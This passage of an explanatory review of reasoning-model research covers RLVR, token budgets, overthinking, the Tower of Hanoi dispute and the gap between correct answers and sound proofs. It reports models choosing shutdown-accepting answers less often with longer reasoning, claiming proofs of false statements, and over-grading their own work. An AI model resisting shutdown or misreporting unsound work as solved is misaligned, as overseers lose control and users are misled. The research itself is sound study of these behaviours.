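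One reason to expect such a limit is that a model trained on its own attempts receives no reward for a problem it never solves, so training has no successful attempt to reinforce. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal proof of this by Davis and Recht.

The limit is less strict than it sounds, because a problem can be practically impossible even when every step is easy. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete the solution about once in 70,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its reliability to 98% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that RLVR improves small steps the model can already do, and that the model then combines them into solutions its base version never produced. Whether that counts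 as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, since the original success rate in this example is above zero but too low to rely on.

The best experimental reply comes from *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), which tracked individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving others that it had once solved, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Overall pass@256 can therefore fall even while the model is learning to solve new problems. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems that the model already solved often could lower pass@256. Much of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured may therefore come from training on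 easy problems for too long.

Finer-grained rewards may also help. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Sun and colleagues in which models learned to solve problems they had never solved before, provided that the reward distinguished better failed attempts from worse ones.

Researchers have also looked for new ability inside the models, with less convincing results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that RLVR appears to build from scratch, including one that responds to the standard phrase introducing a final answer and another that responds to "we can write". These could equally be signs of better-organised problem solving or habits of style. By contrast, *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that training mostly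 amplifies patterns of reasoning established in its earliest stages. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes which answers a model gives without reshaping how the model represents arithmetic errors internally.

Some apparent gains in reasoning from reinforcement learning only make up for an unfamiliar prompt format. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, before reinforcement learning, averaged 7.9% on five benchmarks with DeepSeek's prompt format and 33.1% with the bare question. With suitable training questions, reinforcement learning raised the average to about 40% with either format. A researcher who started from DeepSeek's format would report an improvement of about 32 points, but switching to the bare question would have produced about 25 of those points without any training.

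On this evidence, RLVR mostly makes existing ability more reliable, and it can add some ability on problems slightly too hard for the base model. Experiments that track individual problems contradict the stronger claim that it adds nothing. How much it adds in frontier models is harder to judge, because Yue and colleagues tested models with only up to 32 billion parameters and left open whether much more training would eventually give a model abilities its base model lacks.

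Distillation, or training on a stronger model's chains of thought, doesn't have the same limit. Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its base model at every k. Its training data included solutions that the base model would not have produced by itself.

### Reading the accuracy curves

A reasoning model's score depends on both its training and how much it writes. In 2024, before most reasoning models existed, Snell and colleagues found that a smaller model could match a much larger one if it allocated its test-time compute well, as *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) recounts. Developers could therefore improve results by using more compute for each answer as well as for training.

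*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) shows that models write more on harder problems. Across many problems, long chains might therefore tend to end in wrong answers even if the extra length helped every time. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher has to give the model different token budgets on the same problems.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains how the s1 project, by researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington, used a crude method to control how long a model reasoned. To make the model stop early, the researchers inserted the marker that ends its reasoning and prompted it for a final answer. To make it continue, they blocked that marker and added the word "Wait", after which the model sometimes corrected its own mistake. Accuracy rose with thinking time. The researchers had prepared the model by fine-tuning it on reasoning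 from one of Google's models, which took only about seven GPU-hours and cost a few tens of dollars. Such brief training suggests that the underlying model already had most of the mathematical knowledge it needed.

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) measured the curve in finer steps for s1-32B and for R1-32B, a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On 60 AIME problems, R1-32B scored 28.2% with 500 tokens and 37.8% with 2,000, a gain of 3.2 points for every 500 tokens. Over the same range, s1-32B rose from 24.8% to 33.2%. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens. The gains must have shrunk considerably before then, because at R1-32B's initial rate accuracy would have passed 100%. Beyond some point, further reasoning can make answers worse.

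Longer reasoning can also help a model, or the system around it, judge when to trust an answer. *Is That Your Final Answer?* (2025) found that R1-32B's confidence in its correct answers increased as it spent more tokens. A system that may decline to answer can then give more correct answers while still withholding those below a high confidence threshold.

### One long chain or many short ones

With 12,000 tokens, R1-32B could write one chain of that length or make six separate attempts of 2,000 tokens each. If it had a 37.8% chance of solving any given problem in one of the shorter attempts, at least one of the six would be right 94% of the time. But in practice the chance varies between problems. A model may solve some every time within 2,000 tokens and others never, and repeated attempts don't help with either kind. On a long list of shuffles, for example, every attempt will fail if each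 is too short to fit the steps.

Sampling many attempts also requires a way to pick the right one. Where no program can check the answers, a majority vote works only when the correct answer is the most common one. If a model is right 40% of the time and its errors are widely scattered, the correct answer will almost always win a large vote. But when only 20% of its answers are correct and 30% are the same wrong answer, adding votes makes the result worse. Voting recovers only part of the gap between solving a hard problem on a single attempt and solving it at least once in many, which exceeded 50 percentage points in work by Brown and colleagues cited in *Funnel of Thoughts*.

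Longer chains and voting also work together. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 77.9% to 86.7% when DeepSeek took a vote among 16 long chains per problem, which used about 16 times as many tokens. Voting multiplies the token count by the same factor on easy and hard questions, whereas a reasoning model writes less when the question is easy. It therefore usually makes sense to lengthen the chain first and add voting once extra length has stopped helping.

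### Paying for effort

In 2026, customers of the leading developers usually choose an effort level rather than a number of tokens. They pay by the token, so a setting that lengthens a chain from 500 to 12,000 tokens makes the reasoning cost 24 times as much. On a curve like R1-32B's, most of that money pays for tokens on the flatter part, where each one improves the results less. The extra expense may be worthwhile for a difficult bug but not for a routine question.

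The curve depends on how the developer trained the model, so a longer chain in one model doesn't mean better reasoning than a shorter chain in another. Dr. GRPO saved tokens by removing an accidental incentive for needlessly long answers. *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning* describes a more deliberate approach, in which a model answers the same problems at several levels of effort and then trains on its shortest correct answers. The resulting 32-billion-parameter model matched the teacher model that supplied its first examples and beat other distilled models of its size on mathematics benchmarks.

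Software can also save tokens while a model is running. *Funnel of Thoughts* counts words such as "wait" and treats a high density of them as a sign that a chain has become unproductive. *s1* had added the same word to keep a model thinking. Both uses make sense because rechecking often catches a mistake at first but rarely does after many repetitions. Customers deciding how much effort to buy can run a sample of their own questions at each setting and compare the additional correct answers with the additional cost.

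## When does longer reasoning make the answer worse?

A model that keeps writing after it has solved a problem wastes tokens, and sometimes it also abandons the right answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon et al., 2026) calls the waste "verbose" overthinking and the loss of the right answer "harmful" overthinking. Harm is harder to demonstrate than waste because chains of thought grow long for many reasons, some of which also lead to wrong answers.

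### Hard questions produce long chains

Suppose a model uses 2,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 90% right, and uses 10,000 on each hard question and gets 40% right. Suppose also that another 1,000 tokens per question would raise accuracy by two percentage points on both kinds.

| Questions | Tokens used | Accuracy | Accuracy with 1,000 more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2,000 | 90% | 92% |
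| Hard | 10,000 | 40% | 42% |

More reasoning would have helped on every question, even though accuracy across the pooled answers falls by 50 points over 8,000 tokens. A researcher who pools the answers may wrongly conclude that each extra 1,000 tokens lowers accuracy by about six points.

In real data, longer answers are often less accurate. *When More Thinking Hurts* let R1-32B choose its own length, and the model got 71.9% of answers right when it wrote under 4,000 tokens but only 44.7% when it wrote over 12,000. The long answers came mostly from harder problems. *Know When to Stop* (2026) pools 960 chains from the small model Nemotron-4B, 32 for each problem in AIME 2024, and treats the steady fall in accuracy with length as confirmation that the extra computation is largely unproductive. The pooled curve can't confirm this, because harder problems may account for both the longer chains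 and the lower accuracy. Comparing the 32 attempts at each problem would be a better test.

Other designs remove more of the confusion, though each has its own weakness.

| Design | What it holds constant | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Pool chains from many questions | Nothing | Hard questions produce both long chains and errors |
| Rank several attempts at one question by length | The question | An attempt that has gone wrong may run long as a result |
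| Set different budgets for the same question | The question, and the mix of good and bad attempts | The instruction to think longer may itself change the reasoning |
| Cut one chain at several points and ask for an answer each time | The question and the attempt | Some early answers may be right by luck |

### How many fruits?

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) used both of the middle designs. "Inverse scaling" means performance falls as some resource grows, here the number of reasoning tokens. The researchers built or borrowed four families of tasks: simple counting with distracting details, predicting students' grades from their habits, logic puzzles with many constraints, and questions about behaviour relevant to AI safety.

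In the "controlled" condition, the researchers told Claude and open-weight models to use all of a stated number of tokens, up to 16,384. OpenAI's models got a low, medium or high effort setting. In the "natural" condition, each model answered every question five times with no mention of a budget, and the researchers ranked the five answers by length.

In a typical counting question, the user has an apple and an orange and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two, but the question also includes several irrelevant statements about probability or some lines of Python.

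| Task | Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with mathematical distractors | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% in both conditions | Stable when controlled, slight fall when natural | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors when natural; no clear trend when controlled |
| Counting, with Python distractors | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% when controlled, and by less when natural | Rose when controlled, mixed when natural | Roughly stable |

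The researchers describe five ways longer reasoning failed. Claude models were distracted by irrelevant details, as the table shows. OpenAI's o-series models resisted these distractions but applied complicated solutions to questions that resembled famous puzzles. One such question gives the probability that two people in a room share a birthday and asks how many rooms there are. In the controlled condition, o3 did better when extra distractors hid the resemblance.

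In the grades task, several models moved from sensible assumptions to misleading ones. Hours of study correlated with the real grades at 0.73, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. The problem disappeared in nearly every case when the models were given 8 or 16 examples of students and their grades.

On the logic puzzles, models lost focus in their longest chains, testing one hypothesis after another and repeatedly calling earlier deductions into question. In their shortest chains, they worked through the constraints in order.

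The last failure concerns safety. On multiple-choice questions about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the answer that accepted being switched off 60% of the time without reasoning and 47% of the time with the longest reasoning. On the same kind of test, o3 rose from 72% to 76% and R1 stayed at about 71%. Only Sonnet 4 declined consistently, and it often questioned whether the preference it expressed was real. The result is a good reason to run safety tests at several reasoning lengths, but it is weak evidence about how any model would act.

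The main objection to this work is that a model's confusion may cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answer. For example, a model that misreads a clue early in a puzzle runs into contradictions, writes thousands of tokens trying to resolve them, and then answers wrongly. Stopping it sooner would have used fewer tokens, but the answer would still have been wrong.

This objection applies to the natural condition, where a confused attempt tends to be among the longest of the five attempts. It applies much less to the controlled condition, because the researchers averaged all the answers with the same requested budget. A confused attempt was therefore grouped by the budget it was given, however long it ran.

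The logic puzzle results suggest that confusion matters a good deal. When the models chose how long to reason, longer answers were less accurate in all nine. When the researchers set the budget, accuracy rose with length in Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and o3-mini, and most of the others showed no clear trend. For R1, the paper's main text reports a pronounced decline, but its appendix describes a flat or noisy line. Gema and colleagues suggest that models overthink more when they have no set budget. The pattern can also be explained without assuming that length did any harm, if confusion makes a model both write more and err more. The same may be true of R1's fall from 70% to 30% in the counting task, which also disappeared when the researchers set the budget.

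The Claude models became less accurate at counting when they reasoned longer, whether the researchers told them to spend thousands of tokens or said they need not use the whole budget. The first instruction is a strange one for a question about two pieces of fruit, and it might push a model to find a use for the distractors, but it does not explain the drop on its own. Longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks. The evidence therefore best supports the narrow finding that extra reasoning made some models worse at easy questions surrounded by tempting irrelevant material.

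### Abandoning a right answer

*When More Thinking Hurts* tracked individual problems as the token budget grew. On one counting problem, R1-32B had the correct answer of 220 at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens, it had reasoned that it might have overcounted and changed the answer to 198. The researchers read 80 such reversals. In 54 of them the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected a correct answer, in 16 it tried another method and made a mistake, and in 10 the text became repetitive and unfocused.

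How often this happens is less clear. The paper reports that beyond about 7,000 tokens, R1-32B lost more right answers on AIME than it gained, with 83 losses and 11 gains at 16,000 tokens. But its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, or about half a problem in a set of 60. According to the paper, each count covers all changes from a given budget up to the maximum. Such counts could only shrink as the starting budget rises, yet the reported losses grow from 31 to 83. The reported crossover at 7,000 tokens is therefore doubtful, although the reversals are real.

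The paper's more useful finding is that the best reasoning length increases with difficulty. On MATH-500, a benchmark whose problems are rated by difficulty, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest. The model was tested on the same problems at every token budget, so differences between problems can't explain the peaks. *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning* also found that the best length varies by domain. A single budget will therefore be too long for some questions and too short for others.

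Working mainly with models that reason about images, Caldarella and colleagues cut individual chains after every line and made the model answer from what it had written so far. Stopping each chain at its first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average. On MathVerse, a benchmark of math problems with diagrams, R1-VL's accuracy would have risen from 52.8% to 68.5%. Nobody can use this rule in practice because it requires knowing the right answer in advance.

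The method also counts lucky guesses as solutions. If a model guessed among four options at each of ten cuts, it would pick the right one at least once 94% of the time, and any later change would look like harmful overthinking. Caldarella and colleagues reply that models lost right answers more often on free-form questions, where luck is less likely, than on multiple-choice ones (24% against 11%). This is a fair reply, although the two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reduces the problem by generating several answers at each cut and recording the share that are right.

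A long chain may also contain too little thought about any single idea, a problem researchers call underthinking. If a solution takes 3,000 tokens to work out, a model that tries ten approaches for 1,000 tokens each will write 10,000 tokens without reaching it, even if one of the approaches was correct. Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that models like o1 switched between ideas more often in their wrong answers, and that making switches less likely improved accuracy without retraining. In these cases the model should stay longer with one idea, and cutting the chain short would make the problem worse.

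Another approach is to generate several chains and prefer the shorter ones. Hassid and colleagues run many attempts in parallel, stop when the first few finish, and take a vote among those. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites their work among the evidence that wrong answers often have longer chains than right ones.

Picking the shortest of several attempts can improve accuracy even if length never harms an answer. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts at a question go smoothly, take 4,000 tokens and are right 80% of the time, while the other 40% become confused, take 12,000 tokens and are right 30% of the time. A random attempt is right 60% of the time, but the shortest of several will almost always be a smooth one, and so right about 80% of the time. Length is useful here as a sign of confusion, not a cause of it, so forcing the confused attempts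 to stop at 4,000 tokens would not make them as accurate as the smooth ones.

### Spreading the answers out

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why accuracy first rises and then falls as models reason longer. It tested three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using the "Wait" method from *s1* to extend their reasoning. On GSM-8K, a set of school math problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% at 385 tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000.

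Their explanation treats possible answers as points on a line. The model's answers form a bell curve with mean μ<sub>π</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>π</sub>, and the reward forms another bell curve with mean μ<sub>r</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>r</sub>. The expected reward is then:

E[r] = 1/√(2π(σ<sub>r</sub>² + σ<sub>π</sub>²)) × exp( −(μ<sub>r</sub> − μ<sub>π</sub>)² / (2(σ<sub>r</sub>² + σ<sub>π</sub>²)) )

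When the answers are clustered around a wrong value, spreading them lets some reach the right one, and the exponential term grows. When they are widely spread, more spread puts most of them far from the right value, and the first term shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at σ<sub>r</sub>² + σ<sub>π</sub>² = (μ<sub>r</sub> − μ<sub>π</sub>)². If the two means are closer together than σ<sub>r</sub>, any extra spread is harmful.

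A simpler version gives actual probabilities. Suppose the right answer is 13 and anything between 12.5 and 13.5 counts as correct.

| Standard deviation of the answers | Chance of being right if they centre on 10 | Chance of being right if they centre on 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 38.3% |
| 3 | 8.1% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 4.0% |

In the middle column, the chance rises from 0.6% to 8.1% and then falls, even though the model has learned nothing about the problem. Ghosal and colleagues argue that the early gains from extra thinking are largely this kind of illusion.

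To test the explanation, they measured the entropy of the models' answers, which is zero if a model always gives the same answer and grows as its answers vary. On GSM-8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average chain grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens, which is consistent with the explanation.

The evidence that the gain is an illusion is much weaker. A model that starts at 82% already centres on the right answer for most questions. Those questions belong in the right-hand column, where extra spread only hurts. If spread explained the gain, the improvement on the minority of questions the model was getting wrong would have to outweigh the losses on all the others. A simpler explanation is that the model found some of its mistakes. Mathematical answers also don't behave like points on a line, because a model that makes an algebraic slip isn't more likely to reach the right number just because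 its answer is close.

The entropy figures are also hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. On MATH-500, Ghosal and colleagues report an entropy of 3.0 with the longest chains, where accuracy was still 78.3%. For both to hold, the wrong answers would have to be spread over more than a thousand different values per question. The entropy measure probably also picks up differences in how the model words the same answer. If so, it overstates how much the answers vary.

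Majority voting could help separate the two explanations. Correction would turn some wrong majorities into right ones, while spreading alone would leave the most common answer to each question unchanged, so the vote would not improve. As it stands, the variance model reasonably explains why accuracy falls when a small model is forced to continue far past its usual stopping point, but it doesn't show that the earlier gains came only from spreading.

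Ghosal and colleagues recommend dividing the token budget among several separate chains and taking a vote on their answers. With 16,000 tokens per GSM-8K question, the smallest model scored about 22 points higher this way than with a single long chain. Most of that gap comes from running the single chain far beyond its best length. The vote beat the single chain's peak of 87.3% by about five points and used about fifteen times as many tokens.

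### Towers, boats and a disputed collapse

Reasoning models have sometimes written less on very hard problems than on easier ones. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, reported this using four puzzles whose size could be varied. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also present.

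Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3, allowing up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on large ones. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size at which their accuracy fell to zero. They then wrote less, even though most of their token budget was unused. This drop in length was steepest in o3-mini. The researchers took it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales.

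Critics, including Lawsen and colleagues, replied that the models were running out of tokens. If each move takes ten tokens, 64,000 tokens hold about 6,400 moves, which is enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191). Stopping early might be sensible when the full solution won't fit. The objection is sound for the tallest towers, but failures began at about eight disks, which need only 255 moves. It also doesn't explain why effort fell on Checker Jumping, another of the puzzles, where ten checkers on each side need just 120 moves.

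The River Crossing tests had a worse flaw. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for all the larger groups, which makes the puzzle unsolvable with more than five pairs, and they still gave the models zero on those puzzles. This doesn't explain every failure, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times per puzzle size. When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the model could handle 100 pairs with a boat that held four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs was evidently a poor measure of difficulty.

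Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that no reply came near the output limit. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving back and forth without end. The researchers also warn against reading much into total token counts, because an early mistake ends the run and so lowers the count. But tokens per request also fell once the towers were too tall for the model to solve.

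A small, constant error rate per move could explain much of the collapse. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time will solve the puzzle with eight disks in 77% of attempts, with ten in 36% and with twelve in under 2%. Shojaee and colleagues found that supplying the solution method didn't help, which makes sense if models fail at carrying out the moves. However, a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before the fiftieth move with twelve.

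The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than either side of the dispute first claimed. Reasoning models from the first half of 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures carried out in text, and output limits were only part of the reason. These experiments don't establish a fundamental limit, and we can't infer from them where the models of late 2026 would fail.

### Letting the model choose

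The effort settings of 2026 let the model determine the exact length of its reasoning. Since the best length depends on the question, this should mainly reduce wasted computation on easy questions. *When More Thinking Hurts* had already reported a stopping rule, based on hesitation and changing answers, that reached 97% of peak accuracy with 60% of the computation.

Stopping a model's reasoning early saves tokens but doesn't necessarily keep it from losing a right answer. Caldarella and colleagues found that common early-stopping methods cut verbose overthinking by up to half but did not reduce harmful overthinking. The model also has to judge a question's difficulty correctly, and irrelevant material can mislead it. In Gema and colleagues' counting tasks, chains grew longer with more distractors, although the question was just as easy.

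How much reasoning to use also depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Turning reasoning on raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 12.6% to 22.4%, but it also raised the rate of false answers from 29.1% to 48.1%, apparently because the model attempted more questions. GPT-5 improved on both measures. A customer who would rather have no answer than a wrong one might turn reasoning off for Gemini 2.5 Flash and leave it on for GPT-5.

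Adaptive effort has also made it harder for outsiders to measure how much longer reasoning harms answers. They need the raw trace to cut a chain at several points, and the leading closed models don't return it. They also can't compare answers with and without reasoning on models whose reasoning customers can't switch off. They can still run the same questions at each effort setting and compare the scores.

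## Does a correct answer show that the reasoning was sound?

The accuracy figures so far are based on final answers, and a model can reach a right answer through wrong steps. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had three leading models solve hard physics questions in numbered steps. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step, but that step undermined the argument for the answer in only two of them. The gap between correct answers and sound reasoning has been much wider for other models and tasks, partly because reasoning models learn mostly from rewards for the answer alone.

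### Two errors and the right number of posts

A gardener is fencing a rectangular bed, 8 metres by 5, with a post every metre. The fence is 26 metres long, and a closed loop has as many posts as gaps, so she needs 26 posts. Suppose a model reaches this answer in four steps.

| Step | What the model writes | Is it valid? | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The length is 8 + 5 + 8 + 5 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
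| 2 | That makes 25 metres | No, it makes 26 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | A fence has one more post than it has gaps | No, only a straight fence does | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 25 + 1 = 26 posts | The sum is right, but it rests on steps 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 or 0 |

Outcome supervision rewards the whole chain based on its final answer. Process supervision rewards each valid step, so it marks down the bad sum and the misused rule. Labelling steps takes some judgement, as step 4 shows. One way to avoid this difficulty is to look only for the earliest flaw, as the auditing prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) does. The prompt's list of flaws includes guessing, skipped steps, misused theorems, faulty logic and faulty arithmetic.

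Suppose the model makes ten attempts, adds the extra post every time, and gets the length wrong in one of them. Only that attempt reaches the correct answer, 26, because its two errors cancel. Under GRPO its advantage is +3, against −0.33 for each of the others, so training makes the arithmetic slip more likely. Training on other questions will usually correct this, because the two errors rarely cancel, while an attempt with neither error always succeeds. Outcome rewards do much less to discourage a habit that usually gives the right answer without a valid argument, such as working out three small cases and guessing the general rule.

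Outcome rewards also penalise good steps in chains that reach a wrong answer. According to *Shape of Thought* (2025), many steps in such a chain may still be correct and reusable. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), human annotators marked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to difficult mathematics problems and judged 58% of the steps correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct at every step.

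Process supervision is expensive because somebody has to judge every step. A developer can use a second model as the judge, but that brings back the risk of reward hacking. Yeadon and colleagues cite work by Lightman and colleagues as evidence that models train better on step labels than on answer labels. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) read DeepSeek's experiments with R1 as a hint that rewarding intermediate steps may be counterproductive. Both could be right, since how well step rewards work depends on the quality of the labels.

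### Marks for the argument

Olympiad proofs are a good test of soundness because graders mark the argument. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), starting within hours of when the problems were released. Each model tried each problem four times, and two experts with olympiad experience marked every solution out of seven.

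The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, o3 scored 9.1 and o4-mini scored 8.0. The other seven scored 2.0 or less. At the time, leading models were matching top human competitors in contests graded only on a final number.

The models almost always described the problem as solved. Their most common error was faulty logic, and o3-mini often skipped an essential step by calling it trivial. Petrov and colleagues trace some of the errors to training on final answers. One problem was to find every positive integer k that makes a certain expression a whole number. Alibaba's QwQ correctly deduced that all even numbers work, but gave only the number 2 in the box that models learn to put around a final answer. Models also checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern held in general, a habit that training on final answers doesn't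 penalize if the guessed number is right.

USAMO problems are harder than those in final-answer contests and also require proofs, so comparing scores on the two mixes both effects. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, separated them by grading the proofs behind correct answers to problems from an existing final-answer benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar final-answer scores, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini's accuracy fell by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%. A correct answer was therefore much better evidence of a sound argument from Gemini than from o3.

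In the full corpus, human judges marked 5,062 proofs by six models as correct or incorrect. Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and all but five of those came from o3. When two judges marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each was wrong about 5% of the time if their errors were independent.

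By May 2026, the strongest models had nearly perfect scores on new olympiad proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the team behind the MathArena evaluation platform, reports these results:

| Model | Contests marked on the final answer | USAMO 2026 proofs | False statements the model did not claim to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
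| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

The first two columns use different problems, and the olympiad has only six, so small differences mean little. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.4 on final answers but scored about 21 points lower on proofs. The gap that Petrov and colleagues found has disappeared for the two GPT models on problems of this kind.

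The last column comes from BrokenArXiv, a test made by taking statements from the abstracts of recent papers and altering them to make them false. The model was asked to prove each one, and passed if it recognised that the statement was false or said it could not provide a proof. GPT-5.4 claimed to prove 62% of the false statements, and if the original papers are right, each of those proofs contains an unsound step. The statements to be proved in olympiad problems are true, so a high score on them does not show that a model will notice when no proof exists.

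Research problems also show a gap between correct answers and sound proofs. In *IMProofBench* (2025), GPT-5.4 wrote a complete solution in 49% of cases. On the 45 questions that had both a final answer and a graded proof, it scored 75% on the final-answer parts. Across those questions, final-answer scores correlated with human grades at 0.51, so the answers were a useful but rough guide to the proofs.

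Automated grading has improved too. In 2025, Petrov and colleagues found that o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, while experts gave them 0.9. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of proofs. Most of the models that also served as judges graded their own proofs less accurately than those of other models. For example, o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly and at least 84.8% of those by each other model. On USAMO 2026, GPT-5.4's grades were very close to the final human ones, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 66.1%, compared with a final human score of 47.0%. The human graders were reviewing grades that models had already proposed, which may partly explain the close agreement with GPT-5.4.

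These scores apply only to the finished proofs, because Petrov and colleagues removed the models' thinking before grading. A long chain of thought can contain dozens of abandoned errors and still lead to a clean proof.

### Right paths from invalid searches

Mathematical reasoning in ordinary language has no exact rules for what counts as a valid step. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore trained small models on a task where a program can check every step. Each model had to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid, and its training examples included the steps taken by A*, a standard search algorithm.

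A* keeps a list of cells to explore. It scores each cell as the number of steps taken from the start plus an estimate of the steps left to the goal. It repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest total and adds that cell's free neighbours to the list. The written trace records each cell that the algorithm adds or explores, with both numbers. A checking program replays the trace and rejects it if, for example, it enters a wall, explores a cell that is not on the list, or leads to a path that differs from the model's answer.

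The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from correct traces. Others learned from "swapped" traces, which paired each maze and its correct path with the search record of an unrelated maze. The researchers then trained both kinds of model further with GRPO, rewarding only the path. The table shows each model's results on new mazes of the kind it had trained on.

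| Mazes | Training traces | Correct paths | Valid traces among those | Correct paths after GRPO | Valid traces among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Cave-like, with loops | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Cave-like, with loops | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

A model trained on paths alone solved only 10.0% of the mazes without loops, so writing a trace helped a great deal, even when the trace was about another maze. Models with these swapped traces did as well as or better than models with correct ones. In the cave-like mazes, rewarding the path raised accuracy by 33 points, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell by almost half, so outcome reward evidently did not keep those traces sound. Trace validity stayed high in the mazes without loops.

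Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a valid trace does not reliably predict a correct path, because if it did, every correct path would have a valid trace. That standard is demanding, since one bad operation in thousands of tokens invalidates a trace. Even so, nearly 98% of correct paths on mazes without loops had valid traces. The link was weaker in a separate experiment on mazes whose A* traces were longer than any in training. Only 51.8% of the correct paths in the hardest group had valid traces.

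The swapped result is more striking but harder to extend to large models. These small models had never learned human language, and they copied a fixed format that the researchers chose. A large model has already been trained on a great deal of text in which steps do support conclusions. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an ordinary pretrained model, and report largely consistent results, but the task was still a formal one. The experiments show that a model can learn to give right answers after irrelevant working. They don't measure how often frontier models do so, and testing whether a given trace contributes to its answer requires other experiments.

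### Finding the first false step

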